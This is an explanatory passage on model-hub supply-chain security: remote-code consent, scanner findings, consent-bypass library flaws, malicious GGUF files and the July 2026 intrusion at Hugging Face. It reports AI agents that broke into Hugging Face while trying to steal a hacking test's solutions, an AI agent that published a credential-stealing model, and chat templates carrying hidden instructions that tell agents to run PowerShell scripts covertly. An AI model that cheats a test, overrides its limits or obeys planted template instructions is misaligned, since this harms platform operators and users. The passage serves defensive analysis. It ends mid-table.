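The total of 46,097 repositories, which the paper gives as "around 45,000", probably overstates the number of models that need their own code. The researchers included any repository with a "custom code" tag or with certain file names, such as `hubconf.py` or anything beginning with `modeling_`, and some of these models may load without the file. Some models are also likely to be counted twice, because OpenCSG gained the ability to copy repositories from other hubs in bulk. The researchers give this as a reason for its jump to 3,863 new custom-code repositories in August 2024.

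On Hugging Face, the number of new repositories with custom code rose from fewer than 100 a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the peak to Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which many people adapted and republished. But Alibaba released Qwen3 on April 29, too late to explain much of the peak. The quantised GGUF copies the researchers mention can't explain much of it either, because runtimes such as llama.cpp don't need Python files from the repository.

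A share of 1.74% also doesn't show how often users have to decide whether to run an author's code. One new model like DeepSeek-R1 can attract more users than thousands of obscure ones, and models with new designs are the most likely to need their own code.

None of the five hubs fully isolates an author's code, but Hugging Face otherwise does the most to protect users. However, the researchers point out that the sample code on its model cards carries no warning next to the trust_remote_code setting. OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision software, is the only hub where a person reviews the code first, which it can do because it has only 16 repositories.

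### What four code checkers found

The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, many of them training scripts and old utilities that never run when a user loads the model. To exclude these, Siddiq and colleagues started from the files that a library opens first and used a tool called JARVIS to trace which functions could call which others. This left 67,009 files. The method may miss some code because Python programs can decide what to call while running, so the researchers treat their results as a lower bound.

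They then ran four automatic checkers on these files. The table gives the results for Hugging Face.

| Checker | What it looks for | Repositories flagged | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Risky constructions in Python | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statements (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | Patterns from sets of rules | 1,691 (4.60%) | NumPy used inside PyTorch code (42%) |
| CodeQL | Unsafe paths that data can take through a program | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparisons that might leak a secret through their timing (98%) |
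| YARA | Text and byte patterns, mostly from known malware | 2,562 (6.98%) | Marker of a 3D-drawing format (83%) |

Most of these findings are harmless. An `assert` statement stops a program when a condition doesn't hold, for instance when two layers have incompatible sizes. Bandit warns about it because Python can skip such statements in some modes, so programmers shouldn't use them for security checks. These warnings made up 74,298 of the about 95,000 findings on Hugging Face. (The paper's discussion mistakenly says that such minor warnings affect 60–80% of the flagged repositories, when its tables count findings.) The researchers cite an earlier measurement of 91% precision for Bandit, but a correct warning about an `assert` statement is still harmless.

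Bandit's second-largest group, with 10,097 findings, is passwords written into the code. Many of these are probably false alarms, because Bandit flags text assigned to variables with names such as "password", "secret" or "token", and language model code often uses "token" to mean a piece of text that a model reads. The most common finding that Bandit rates as highly severe, with 56 cases, is a template setting that can make web pages unsafe.

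Semgrep's results look more relevant, though its most common warning, about mixing two numerical libraries, mainly concerns speed and conversion to other formats. It also found 1,557 uses of pickle with PyTorch and 494 uses of `eval`, a function that runs text as code. Siddiq and colleagues treat these as serious risks, but how serious they are depends on who the attacker is. A malicious author doesn't need a flaw in the model's code, because the user has already agreed to run whatever the author writes. The flaws matter when the author is honest and someone else can supply the pickle file or the text that `eval` runs.

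The same applies to CodeQL's 34,132 timing warnings. An attacker can sometimes work out a secret by measuring how long a program takes to compare it with a guess. The attack requires a secret and an outsider who can submit guesses, and loading a model on a laptop usually involves neither. The researchers accept that these warnings may not always point to flaws an attacker could use.

YARA came closest to a search for malware. Besides the marker for 3D drawings, it mostly matched signs of VirtualBox and QEMU, which run one computer inside another. Some malware checks for these programs to avoid being studied. The VirtualBox and QEMU rules each matched 1,260 times on Hugging Face, 164 times on ModelScope and six times on PyTorch Hub, so the same files probably triggered both. The paper's conclusion refers to "malicious code" in this category, but its results section says the matches are not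 clear evidence of malware, and the study confirms no malicious repository.

That is only mildly reassuring. YARA recognises patterns that somebody has already described, and the researchers could use rules from just 25 of 70 public collections because the others were out of date. A new program that reads a few passwords and sends them to a website may match none of these rules. The other three tools might not flag it either, since legitimate programs also read files and use the network.

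The results for the smaller hubs are harder to interpret. Bandit flagged 12 of OpenMMLab's 16 repositories and 12 of PyTorch Hub's 26, which are high percentages but very few cases. Its rate for OpenCSG was 32%, almost five times its rate for ModelScope, while Semgrep's rate was higher for ModelScope. The study is good evidence that authors publish careless code on all five hubs, but it provides little evidence about how many of them mean harm.

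### What developers think the setting does

Siddiq and colleagues also studied what developers write about the setting and about `trust_repo`, its equivalent on PyTorch Hub. They searched forums, Stack Overflow and GitHub, kept 612 posts that discussed the settings in substance, and sorted the concerns into themes.

Some developers misunderstood the setting, in three ways. Some thought it only let the library read a model's metadata, when it runs the author's program. Others confused it with pinning, and believed that choosing a version also granted permission to run the code, or that granting permission also chose a version. A third group expected it to work the same way for every model and library.

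The first misconception is the most dangerous, because someone who holds it can consent without knowing that a program is involved. The second can also do harm, because a developer who thinks the setting fixes the version will expect to keep running the code they read, but may get new code each time the author changes it.

Many other posts were about getting models to work. People reported that the setting had no effect when they loaded a model through a higher-level function, or that it wasn't accepted by a cloud service. Some didn't know where to put it. Others refused to use it, for security reasons or because the rules of a public model ranking prohibited it, and edited the model's files or the library instead. Developers who worried about malicious code often couldn't tell which files would run, or how the code would be isolated, if at all.

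The sample can't show how common any of these views are. GitHub issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) make up 519 of the 612 posts, and the researchers considered only those with the setting's name in the title. People rarely open an issue about a setting that works, so complaints are bound to be over-represented, and developers who agree to run the code without much thought don't post about it.

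Two of the researchers chose the relevant posts separately, and their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of posts on which they agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 60% agreement, a kappa of 0.50 means that they agreed on 80% of posts. A senior colleague settled the disagreements, so another team might have chosen a noticeably different set. The score covers only the selection of posts. The researchers assigned the themes together and resolved differences in weekly meetings. The misconceptions are still useful as examples, since one clear post is enough to show that somebody held a mistaken belief.

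### Code that ran without consent

Leaving the setting off is supposed to stop a model's author from running code on a user's machine. In 2026, researchers published several flaws in Hugging Face's own libraries that let an author's code run even with the setting off.

One vulnerability involved attention kernels, small programs that speed up the step in which a language model relates the parts of a text to one another. The Transformers library can download these kernels from Hugging Face. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains that the library copied every entry in a model's configuration file into its own settings, including an internal one that determined which kernel to use. A model's author could set this entry to the name of a repository, and the library would download and run the Python package there. The programmers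 had evidently thought about this entry, because the library removed it when saving a configuration file, but it didn't remove the entry when reading one.

The flaw was present from August 29, 2025 to March 4, 2026, in Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, which people downloaded about 232 million times in that period. Attackers could exploit it only if the user had also installed the optional `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads, less than 1% as many. Pluto Security, which sells security products, argues that this condition concentrated the risk without reducing it, because the package is common on powerful servers that hold valuable credentials. Those servers are attractive targets, but the package's small share of downloads suggests that most users were not exposed. Downloads don't equal users, though, and a company can get the package in a ready-made system image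 without downloading it separately.

Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, reports that version 5.3.0 requires explicit consent for outside kernels. Users were slow to adopt it. Nearly three months later, vulnerable versions still had 7 to 8 million downloads a week, about 23% of the total.

A second flaw let a model's author turn on `trust_remote_code` for the user. It affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images and that Transformers supports directly. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, Transformers 5.2.0 read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the model's configuration file and applied it when loading one of the model's components. That value overrode the user's setting, even if the user had explicitly set it to false.

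The diffusers library had a different weakness. It checked for consent while downloading a model but loaded the code in a later step, so any code the check missed ran without permission. If the user hadn't named a custom program, the later step looked for a file called `None.py`, because Python had turned the empty value into the word "None". The check didn't look for that file, so an author could include it in an otherwise normal repository, and the model would still produce images as expected.

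OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes three more variants with the same cause. In one, the user combined a model from one repository with a program from another, and the check searched only the model's repository. The other two affected people who loaded a model from their own disk. With nothing to download, the library skipped the download step, which included the check. Companies that kept internal copies of models, as security researchers recommend, could therefore lose this protection.

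Zaban and Shani also found a problem of timing. The library fetched the configuration file first and the remaining files in a separate request about 0.3 seconds later. If the author added custom code between the two requests, the check would see the harmless version and the library would run the harmful one. Nobody can time this for a particular victim, but an author with a popular repository could make the change repeatedly and wait for someone to fall into the gap. If downloads are spread evenly over the day, each change catches on average

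$$0.3 \times \frac{\text{first-time downloads per day}}{86{,}400}$$

people, since a day has 86,400 seconds. With 10,000 first-time downloads a day, this comes to about 0.035, or one victim for every 29 changes. People who arrived while the harmful version was up would see the usual request for consent, so a slow or careless attacker would leave witnesses.

On March 19, Zafran reported the two flaws it had found in diffusers, and Hugging Face released version 0.38.0 on April 30. This version checks for consent at the point where the library loads the code, which also closes the three variants.

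Zaban and Shani found a related flaw in Transformers that affects users who have agreed to run an author's code. The library records the exact version of a repository when it reads the configuration, but in some cases doesn't pass it to the step that fetches the code. If the author publishes new code between the two steps, the library prints a warning about the new files but runs them anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem.

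Most of these flaws required particular versions or unusual ways of loading a model, and the timing attacks required control of a busy repository. But they all reflect the same weakness, which is that refusing remote code protects the user only if the library checks for permission on every route by which it can run outside code. The kernel feature had added a route without that check. The study by Siddiq and colleagues doesn't cover this risk because its threat model assumes that victims have turned the setting on.

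### An attack that needed only consent

According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's research, an AI agent published the fake model `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` on November 24, 2026, with the same credential stealer in three places. It was in the Python files that run when a user allows remote code and in two pickle files, and a third attempt used the chat template.

Default settings block two of these routes for most users. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has blocked programs hidden in pickle files unless the user overrides it, and Transformers processes chat templates in a restricted environment, though some servers that run models don't. In the remaining route, a user who set `trust_remote_code=True` would run the stealer before the library had read any weights. This route required no software flaw or outdated version.

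The program ran first on the agent's own machine. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test sent the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This model had no weights, so a scanner that examines weights files had nothing to check, and Hugging Face showed no warning. A user would soon have noticed that the model couldn't answer anything, but only after the program had run.

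JFrog found no real victims, so the case is weak evidence about how many people agree to such requests. The fake Qwen2 models from September, which also relied on remote code, are better evidence that some people do, because the researchers watched several machines start mining cryptocurrency. A perfect consent check would not have helped these users, since the library did what they had asked.

### Ways to rely less on consent

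Developers in the discussions that Siddiq and colleagues studied asked for native support, which means including a model's code in the library itself. The repository then needs only weights and settings, and users no longer have to rely on the author's program, only on the library's maintainers, whom they relied on already. But maintainers need time to review and look after each design, so the newest models may still need remote code, and rare ones may never get support. Native code can also have flaws, as it did with LightGlue.

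Native support also makes some requests for consent suspicious. Transformers has long supported the standard Llama, Mistral and Qwen2 designs, so an ordinary retrained version of one of them has no obvious need for its own Python files. The AI agent's two fakes and the fake Qwen2 models all used these names. The consent prompt could show that the library already supports the named design, which would be more informative than a general warning that the repository contains code. A warning would work better than a ban because some honest authors modify standard designs.

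Reading the code is more practical than the totals suggest. The 67,009 files that can run during loading average about one and a half per repository, and an experienced programmer could often read these before using a model at work. Few other users could, and a skilled attacker can make harmful code look ordinary. A review also gives little protection unless the user pins the version they read. People who republish a lab's model often copy its Python files unchanged, so a hub could review the lab's version once and use hashes to identify and mark exact copies. Siddiq and colleagues expect many attackers to use altered copies, which would lack the mark.

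A sandbox, which separates a program from the rest of the computer, works even if nobody reads the code. Digregorio and colleagues found that Kaggle relies mainly on sandboxing, because its users can run models in isolated notebooks on Kaggle's servers. But the agent's program looked for passwords and keys in the environment where the model was running, so a sandbox would have helped little if they were inside it. Blocking unknown websites wouldn't have stopped the program from sending them out, because it uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, which model servers often have to reach. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

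Hugging Face could also remove the setting and refuse to run authors' code. This would have stopped the agent's second model, and by the count above it would affect at most 1.74% of repositories. But those include many new designs, and their users would look for other ways to run them. Some developers already edit files by hand to avoid the setting, and the fake Privacy Filter spread because people were willing to download a script and run it themselves. Removing the setting would not have fixed the kernel flaw either, because that code came through a separate feature.

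Without waiting for Hugging Face to decide, organisations can forbid remote code on servers that hold customer data or cloud credentials, and let researchers try new models on machines that contain nothing worth stealing. A flaw in the libraries could still let remote code run despite the setting, so the servers also need current versions.

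## Malicious GGUF files: relying on repackagers and malware scans

People who run GGUF files in programs such as llama.cpp or LM Studio rely on the hub's malware scans and on whoever made the file, often a stranger who converted somebody else's model. They don't have to decide whether to allow remote code. On November 26, 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for a project called Malspark and found five malicious GGUF models. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag them.

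### From Alibaba to a laptop

`Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF` was the most popular of the five, with 1,488 downloads. Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about nine billion weights. The repository's name suggests that someone called Huihui then "abliterated" the model, which means altering its weights so that it stops refusing requests, and that the account Mir2k converted the result to GGUF. But the name doesn't prove that Mir2k started from Huihui's version.

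The last user could find out a lot about Alibaba, but its documentation described the model before two other parties had changed it. The user could also look up Huihui's other models, but would learn nothing from them about what Mir2k had done to this one. Mir2k's account was new and had no track record. On November 22 it had created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report on the attack, says that the empty ones were named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. Mir2k had apparently reserved them for later fakes.

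The user probably knew that Hugging Face scans files, but not what it scans for. The runtime had the best record of anything the user relied on, and it worked as its programmers intended.

The user had some reason to accept a stranger's file. Labs rarely publish versions of their models without refusals, so people who want one have to get it from somebody else, and they need a quantised copy if their computer is small. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). All five malicious repositories advertised models of this kind. KIberblick points out that such models aren't automatically harmful, and suggests checking who made a quantised copy, how long their account has been active, and whether they explain how they produced the file. Mir2k's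 account would clearly have failed the check on how long it had been active.

### The hidden program and the altered template

The start of a GGUF file lists where each block of weights begins and ends. A runtime reads those blocks and ignores anything after the last one. Mir2k attached a Windows program there, so the model still loaded and answered normally. In one of the two Mir2k models, the program was also compressed, without the patterns scanners use to recognise a program. This doesn't work with safetensors, because its loader rejects any file with data beyond its declared weights.

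The hidden program could not start by itself and depended on the chat template. Mir2k uploaded the two models on November 22 and 24 with harmless templates, then replaced both on November 26. The new templates told the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied this command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, the command extracted the hidden program from the model file and ran it. The program was a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control the computer. It could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

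The chat window doesn't show the text that a template adds, so users who saw the command would have assumed that the model had suggested it. People who use models for technical work often run the commands that models suggest.

The other three repositories came from an account called timdedid, which published identical copies of a small Qwen model and aimed them at people who work in computer security. When the user's message contained a common phrase such as "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling AI agents with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it out of sight. No one had to copy anything, but the attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

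The "2400+ victims" in the title of Düzgün's report is a count of downloads, and the number of infections is probably far lower. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 received the trojan without the template that activated it, and later users still had to run the command. Downloads kept rising after the scan and reached 2,807 by November 28, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

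Hugging Face has since disabled all five repositories, but this doesn't remove the copies on users' disks or on other platforms. On November 29, KIberblick found one of the timdedid files on Ollama, another service for downloading models, with 173 downloads. The file's hash matched the one in Düzgün's report, so Ollama could have identified it without analysing it.

### Why a check at upload was not enough

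Suppose a company examined the template in one of Mir2k's models on November 24 and approved the repository. If its servers always fetched the newest version, they would have received the altered template two days later. Pinning the approved version would have blocked the altered template, but the pinned file would still have contained the inactive trojan.

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, and starts a scan at each commit. GGUF files contain their own templates, so Mir2k had to publish new versions of the files to change the templates, which should have triggered new scans. The delay between upload and activation therefore explains how a company's one-off review could fail, but not why the hub's scans did.

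One possible reason is the size of the files. In the Hugging Face forum thread *ClamAV*, a user asked how the hub could scan large models when ClamAV can't handle files over 2 GB. KIberblick reports that Hugging Face's documentation now limits the scan to files below that size. At four bits per weight, a model with nine billion weights takes up about 4.5 GB, so ClamAV may never have examined the most popular of the five. To scan everything in full, Hugging Face would have to read the 2.56 petabytes held in the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, an average of about 11 GB each. At one gigabyte per second, the reading would take a month.

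Size is a less likely explanation for the timdedid files, which contained a model with 1.7 billion weights. At eight bits per weight or fewer, they would have been under the limit. But they contained no program for a virus scanner to find, only a few sentences of instructions in a template.

### Pickle files and the scanners built for them

The hub's scanners were originally a response to pickle files, which can run a program when opened. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub displays each pickle file's imports, which are the outside functions it calls. There is little reason for a file of weights to call a function that opens a network connection, so an expert can often spot a problem in this list. The page also advises people to load models from users and organisations they trust, but this is little help to people who rely on the scan to decide whom to trust.

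Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Models Are Codes* that such tools look for the names of particular libraries and functions instead of analysing what the code does. The tools can flag harmless code that uses a listed function and miss harmful code that its author has disguised. The researchers built MalHug, which extracts the code from models and dataset-loading scripts. It then traces how data moves through the code, for instance from a password file to a network connection, and compares the result with known patterns of attack.

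MalHug ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Among more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, it found 91 malicious models (about one in 7,700) and nine malicious loading scripts. Some gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and others stole passwords from browsers.

Zhao and colleagues classed GGUF as secure, meaning that no one then knew of a way for a GGUF file to run code when opened. The files from November 2026 don't contradict this, because no code runs when a user merely loads them. The attackers got around the format's protection by having the model produce a command and relying on a person or an agent to run it.

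In 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two models whose malicious pickle files had escaped detection, and named the technique nullifAI. According to Heise's *Hugging Face*, scanners from ClamAV and Protect AI found no problem, and Hugging Face's own tool, Picklescan, apparently didn't recognise the file as pickle. The files were broken, so Picklescan couldn't read them properly. They were still dangerous because Python carries out the instructions in a pickle file in order, so a program near the beginning runs before Python reaches the damaged part and stops with an error. Heise thought the model it described looked like a test of the method, not a real attack.

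ReversingLabs also criticised the tool's reliance on a list of dangerous functions. Researchers at Checkmarx, another security firm, had already found functions that could run code but weren't on the list. Python and its add-on libraries contain so many functions that such a list will always have gaps. Attackers can also test their files against the scanner before publishing them.

A loader can instead permit only the functions that a legitimate model needs. *PickleBall* (Kellas and colleagues, 2025) identifies these functions from the source code of the library that the model was made for, then blocks everything else while the file loads. This is much stronger protection than a list of forbidden functions, because an attacker can use only the few functions that the library already uses. In the researchers' tests, it stopped every malicious model but loaded only 79.8% of the legitimate ones.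 Since malicious models are rare, nearly all the models it refuses in ordinary use will be harmless, and users who learn this may go back to loading them without protection.

### What "no issue found" means

Hugging Face now uses several companies' scanners. Cisco provides an updated version of ClamAV for every public file. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* pages describe one scanner from Protect AI, which looks for harmful pickle and Keras files among others, and one from JFrog. JFrog's scanner analyses the code it finds in a model because, as Hugging Face notes, such code isn't always malicious. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, announced that it would also share its results with the hub. Cisco, Protect AI and JFrog all sell security products, and the hub gives them publicity and many files to study.

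Using more scanners catches more attacks, but their results can conflict. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face can label a model dangerous when JFrog's own product does not, or vice versa.

"No issue found" means that one scanner, using the rules it had that day, found no match in the parts of the file it could read. The result applies only to that version of the file. It doesn't show who made the file or what the model will answer, and it covers a chat template only if the scanner has rules for templates. According to Hugging Face, a file with no result may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. A user could easily mistake a missing result for a clean one.

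Even a correct warning may not protect users. In an early test, Protect AI found that people who loaded a flagged model with a line of code received no warning, because the hub displayed it only on the website. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a repository that Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe but left open to the public. Its pickle files searched the computer, read sensitive files and contacted an outside server. Many flags are wrong, which is a reason not to remove every flagged repository automatically, but users must then work out which flags to take seriously.

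### Experiments with chat templates

Attacks through templates were publicly known well before November 2026. The company Pillar Security demonstrated one in July 2025. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, later surveyed GGUF templates. Its paper, *Trust at Inference Time*, says the demonstration showed how little of their models' input most practitioners can see.

Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well such attacks work. They changed only the templates, leaving the original makers' published weights unchanged. Each altered template behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the conversation, then added hidden instructions.

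They first tested eighteen models in ordinary conversations. When the trigger was present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another test, the templates made models include a web address chosen by the attacker in more than 80% of cases. Without the trigger, the researchers measured no loss of quality, so a user who tested the model before adopting it would have had no reason to suspect it.

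They then tested agents that use tools, in 3,868 runs on two benchmarks. The altered templates could take over the agents' use of tools, and none of the benchmarks' own defences prevented it. Those defences are meant for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. A filter that checks incoming messages finds only the user's harmless question, because the template adds the harmful instruction. In a third experiment, one poisoned model compromised a real system of several cooperating agents and made it pass harmful code to other software.

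The poisoned files also passed every security scan on Hugging Face. For anyone relying on the scans, this is the most important result, and the timdedid files later confirmed it outside the laboratory. The success rates are less certain to carry over to real attacks, because the researchers chose the triggers, instructions and tasks, and a real attacker doesn't know which model settings and permissions a victim will use. *BadTemplate*, published the same month, describes a similar attack that adds a hidden instruction to the system prompt (the general instructions a model receives before a conversation) when the model is sorting texts into categories. Two groups found the same weakness at about the same time, which suggests that it isn't hard to find.

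For the person with the medical model on a laptop, these results mean that a repackager can make the model give wrong answers without training it, and comparing the weights with the original would not reveal the change. However, people can read and replace a template, unlike behaviour trained into the weights. ThreatRoundup recommends giving the runtime a reviewed template so that it ignores the one in the file. The original lab's template is usually a good choice, unless a later modifier trained the model to expect a different format.

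Düzgün also published a free tool, gguf-radar, which checks the template and any bytes after the weights, and can rebuild a clean file. KIberblick noted that the tool had been public for only two days and advised people to read its code and run it in isolation. People who use it to check a stranger's model file are still relying on a stranger's program, although the program is short enough to check.

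### How many alarms would be real

Suppose that a scanner catches all five malicious models but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other repositories with GGUF files. Both figures are for illustration, and few real scanners are this good. The scanner would raise about 226 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{5}{5 + 0.001 \times 226{,}305} \approx 0.022$$

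Only about 2% of the alarms would be real, even though the scanner is right about 99.9% of harmless repositories, because there are about 45,000 harmless repositories for every malicious one. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only one in 45,000 harmless repositories.

False alarms matter more to users than to the hub. A user who has heard that 98% of warnings are false will probably ignore one. Hugging Face could have an expert check all 231 alarms. At an hour each, this would take one person about six weeks, which a company of its size could afford, though new uploads would keep adding to the work.

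The hub could also reduce false alarms by concentrating on repositories where attacks are more likely. All five malicious models claimed to be free of refusals. About 6,500 models had tags of this kind in July, so the rate of malicious models in this group is about one in 1,300, instead of one in 45,000. The same scanner would raise about six or seven false alarms in this group, and over 40% of its alarms would be real. The comparison is rough because the July count includes other file formats and the number has changed since. Attackers could also easily respond by choosing a different kind of model.

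Published totals of scan findings need the same caution. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%. If malicious models were as common as in the study by Zhao and colleagues, four million models would include around 520, equal to 1% of the number flagged. Most of the other flagged models presumably contain risky code written without malicious intent, like the code behind the thousands of minor warnings that Siddiq and colleagues found in models' Python files.

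A clean scan result adds little reassurance because known attacks are already rare. A randomly chosen repository with GGUF files has about a one in 45,000 chance of being one of the five. If a scanner catches nine out of ten attacks, a clean result lowers this to about one in 450,000. If it can't recognise this kind of attack, the chance doesn't change.

### Five models out of three million

Düzgün's result suggests that malicious models are extremely rare. Someone who downloads a GGUF model at random is very unlikely to get one of the five malicious ones, and even then would have to run a strange command or give an agent too much freedom to be harmed. Users who follow basic precautions have little to fear from the attacks this scan found.

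But five is a minimum, because the count covers only one day and only GGUF models with hidden data or suspicious templates, not pickle files or remote code. According to ThreatRoundup, Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories belonging to the AI agent that published fake Llama and Mistral models two days before the November 26 scan, so the scan could not find them. Düzgün also reproduced two other ways of hiding data in a GGUF file, but nobody has yet reported either in a real attack.

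Düzgün's scan examined 572,184 templates without running them. That is more than the number of repositories with GGUF files, because models in other formats have templates too. Some templates would be hard for any scanner to classify. An instruction to run a PowerShell command stands out, but an instruction to recommend one brand of medicine, or to give slightly wrong doses when a certain drug comes up, consists of ordinary sentences. Many legitimate templates also include instructions for the model, so a scanner would have to determine which instructions are in the user's interest.

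The number of malicious repositories is also a poor measure of how many people are at risk, because a few models get far more downloads than the rest. Even among the five malicious models, one accounted for 61% of the downloads. In the autumn listing on Hugging Face, the repackaged model `unsloth/flint-GGUF` had about 73 times as many downloads as all five together. If an attacker took over the account behind such a repository, as happened to the maintainer of the npm package keyv, the number of malicious repositories would rise by only one.

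## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: relying on the platform itself

Hugging Face stores the models, scans them, counts the downloads and awards the badges, so users who rely on any of these also rely on the security of the company's computers. In July 2026, intruders got into those computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. The company published a much longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27.

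The intruders were AI agents running on OpenAI models. They broke in while trying to solve a test of their hacking skills, and OpenAI says the break-in was unintended. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, which they had guessed the platform might host.

### From an uploaded dataset to several clusters

When someone uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's servers process it automatically, for instance to make it searchable on the website. The program that does this, called a processing worker, reads a configuration file in which the uploader states where the data are. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, a firm that sells tools for managing credentials, points out that the agents at first controlled only such a file.

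The agents first listed files on the worker's own disk as the data. The worker checked web addresses against a list of permitted ones, which had blocked the agents' earlier attempts, but it didn't check local files, so it exposed its own passwords and part of its source code. Later, the agents put a template written in Jinja, the language of chat templates, where the worker expected a number. The worker ran the template, which let the agents run programs inside Hugging Face's systems.

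From then on, the agents mostly used credentials they came across. Ten of the twelve steps that Delinea identifies consisted of reading something the agents could already access. One read gave them 136 keys that Hugging Face had stored together. Several clusters (groups of servers managed as one) shared a credential that had administrator rights on all of them because of a set-up error. The agents also obtained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze.

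The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face over a weekend. The company's monitoring software connected the warning signs but didn't rate them as urgent, so it didn't alert the staff on call. The security team cut off the agents' access on July 13.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, starting from July 9, before the agents reached its systems. That total is a poor measure of the damage. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed, and Delinea assigns only 271 of them to the phases that reached the company's internal systems.

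### The platform opens strangers' files

Hugging Face relies on its software to handle whatever strangers send, and security researchers had shown twice in 2024 how this could go wrong.

In February of that year HiddenLayer, the firm that later found the fake Privacy Filter, described a weakness in a service that converted models from pickle to safetensors. The service loaded a repository's pickle file, saved the weights in the safer format, and proposed the new file to the repository's owner through an account called SFconvertbot. HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could submit a malicious pickle file to take over the service, steal the bot's token, and then propose changes to any repository on the hub in the bot's name.

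To the owner, such a proposal would have looked like routine maintenance by Hugging Face. The new file couldn't have run code, but it could have contained different weights. The owner could have checked for this by comparing the new weights with the originals, because conversion leaves every number unchanged. But people use a conversion service to save work, and few would have thought to check the platform's own bot. The attack HiddenLayer described was hypothetical.

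Two months later, the cloud-security firm Wiz published a test of Hugging Face's service for running models online. Its researchers uploaded a malicious pickle model, and when the service ran it, their code ran in a cluster that also held other customers' models. The code could contact the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies servers with temporary credentials. The researchers used these credentials to gain enough access to put other customers' private models at risk. They also found that hosted apps shared a store of software images (programs packaged with everything they need to run), where one customer could have overwritten another's images. Wiz worked with Hugging Face on fixes and recommended preventing customers' programs from contacting the metadata service.

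In July 2026 the agents obtained a server's credentials from the same kind of metadata service, this time through the dataset workers. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked the route across the cluster only after the intrusion. It had evidently not applied the precaution Wiz recommended to these workers, although they also opened strangers' files. Secure Blink, another security firm, reports that intruders obtained authentication secrets from Hugging Face's app-hosting service in a separate breach in 2024.

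In the three cases that began with an uploaded file, Hugging Face opened the file on a machine with access to valuable credentials. The platform has more reason than any user to keep credentials away from such machines, because it opens far more files from strangers.

### What "no evidence of tampering" meant

For people who download models, the most important statement in the July 16 disclosure was that Hugging Face had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted apps). The same sentence described the company's own software as "verified clean", which is a stronger claim because it means that someone checked the software. "No evidence" means only that the investigators hadn't seen any sign of tampering, which could be true even if they hadn't checked the models, datasets and Spaces.

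The wording became firmer on July 27. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary, which states that the agents accessed five customer datasets that seemed related to the test, and that no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages "were affected". Others had already dropped the qualification. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from a group that monitors internet attacks, restates the July 16 statement as "No public models, datasets, or Spaces were tampered with". This may well be true, but Hugging Face hadn't yet claimed it.

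In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach recommends treating access, modification and publication as separate claims. The agents had access to some source code and permission to modify it, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it published. Dubach calls such statements "bounded findings" because each covers only what the investigators examined.

The table lists the main findings, as Delinea, Dubach and noze report them, and how far each applies to a downloaded model.

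| What Hugging Face examined | What it found | What this implies for a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
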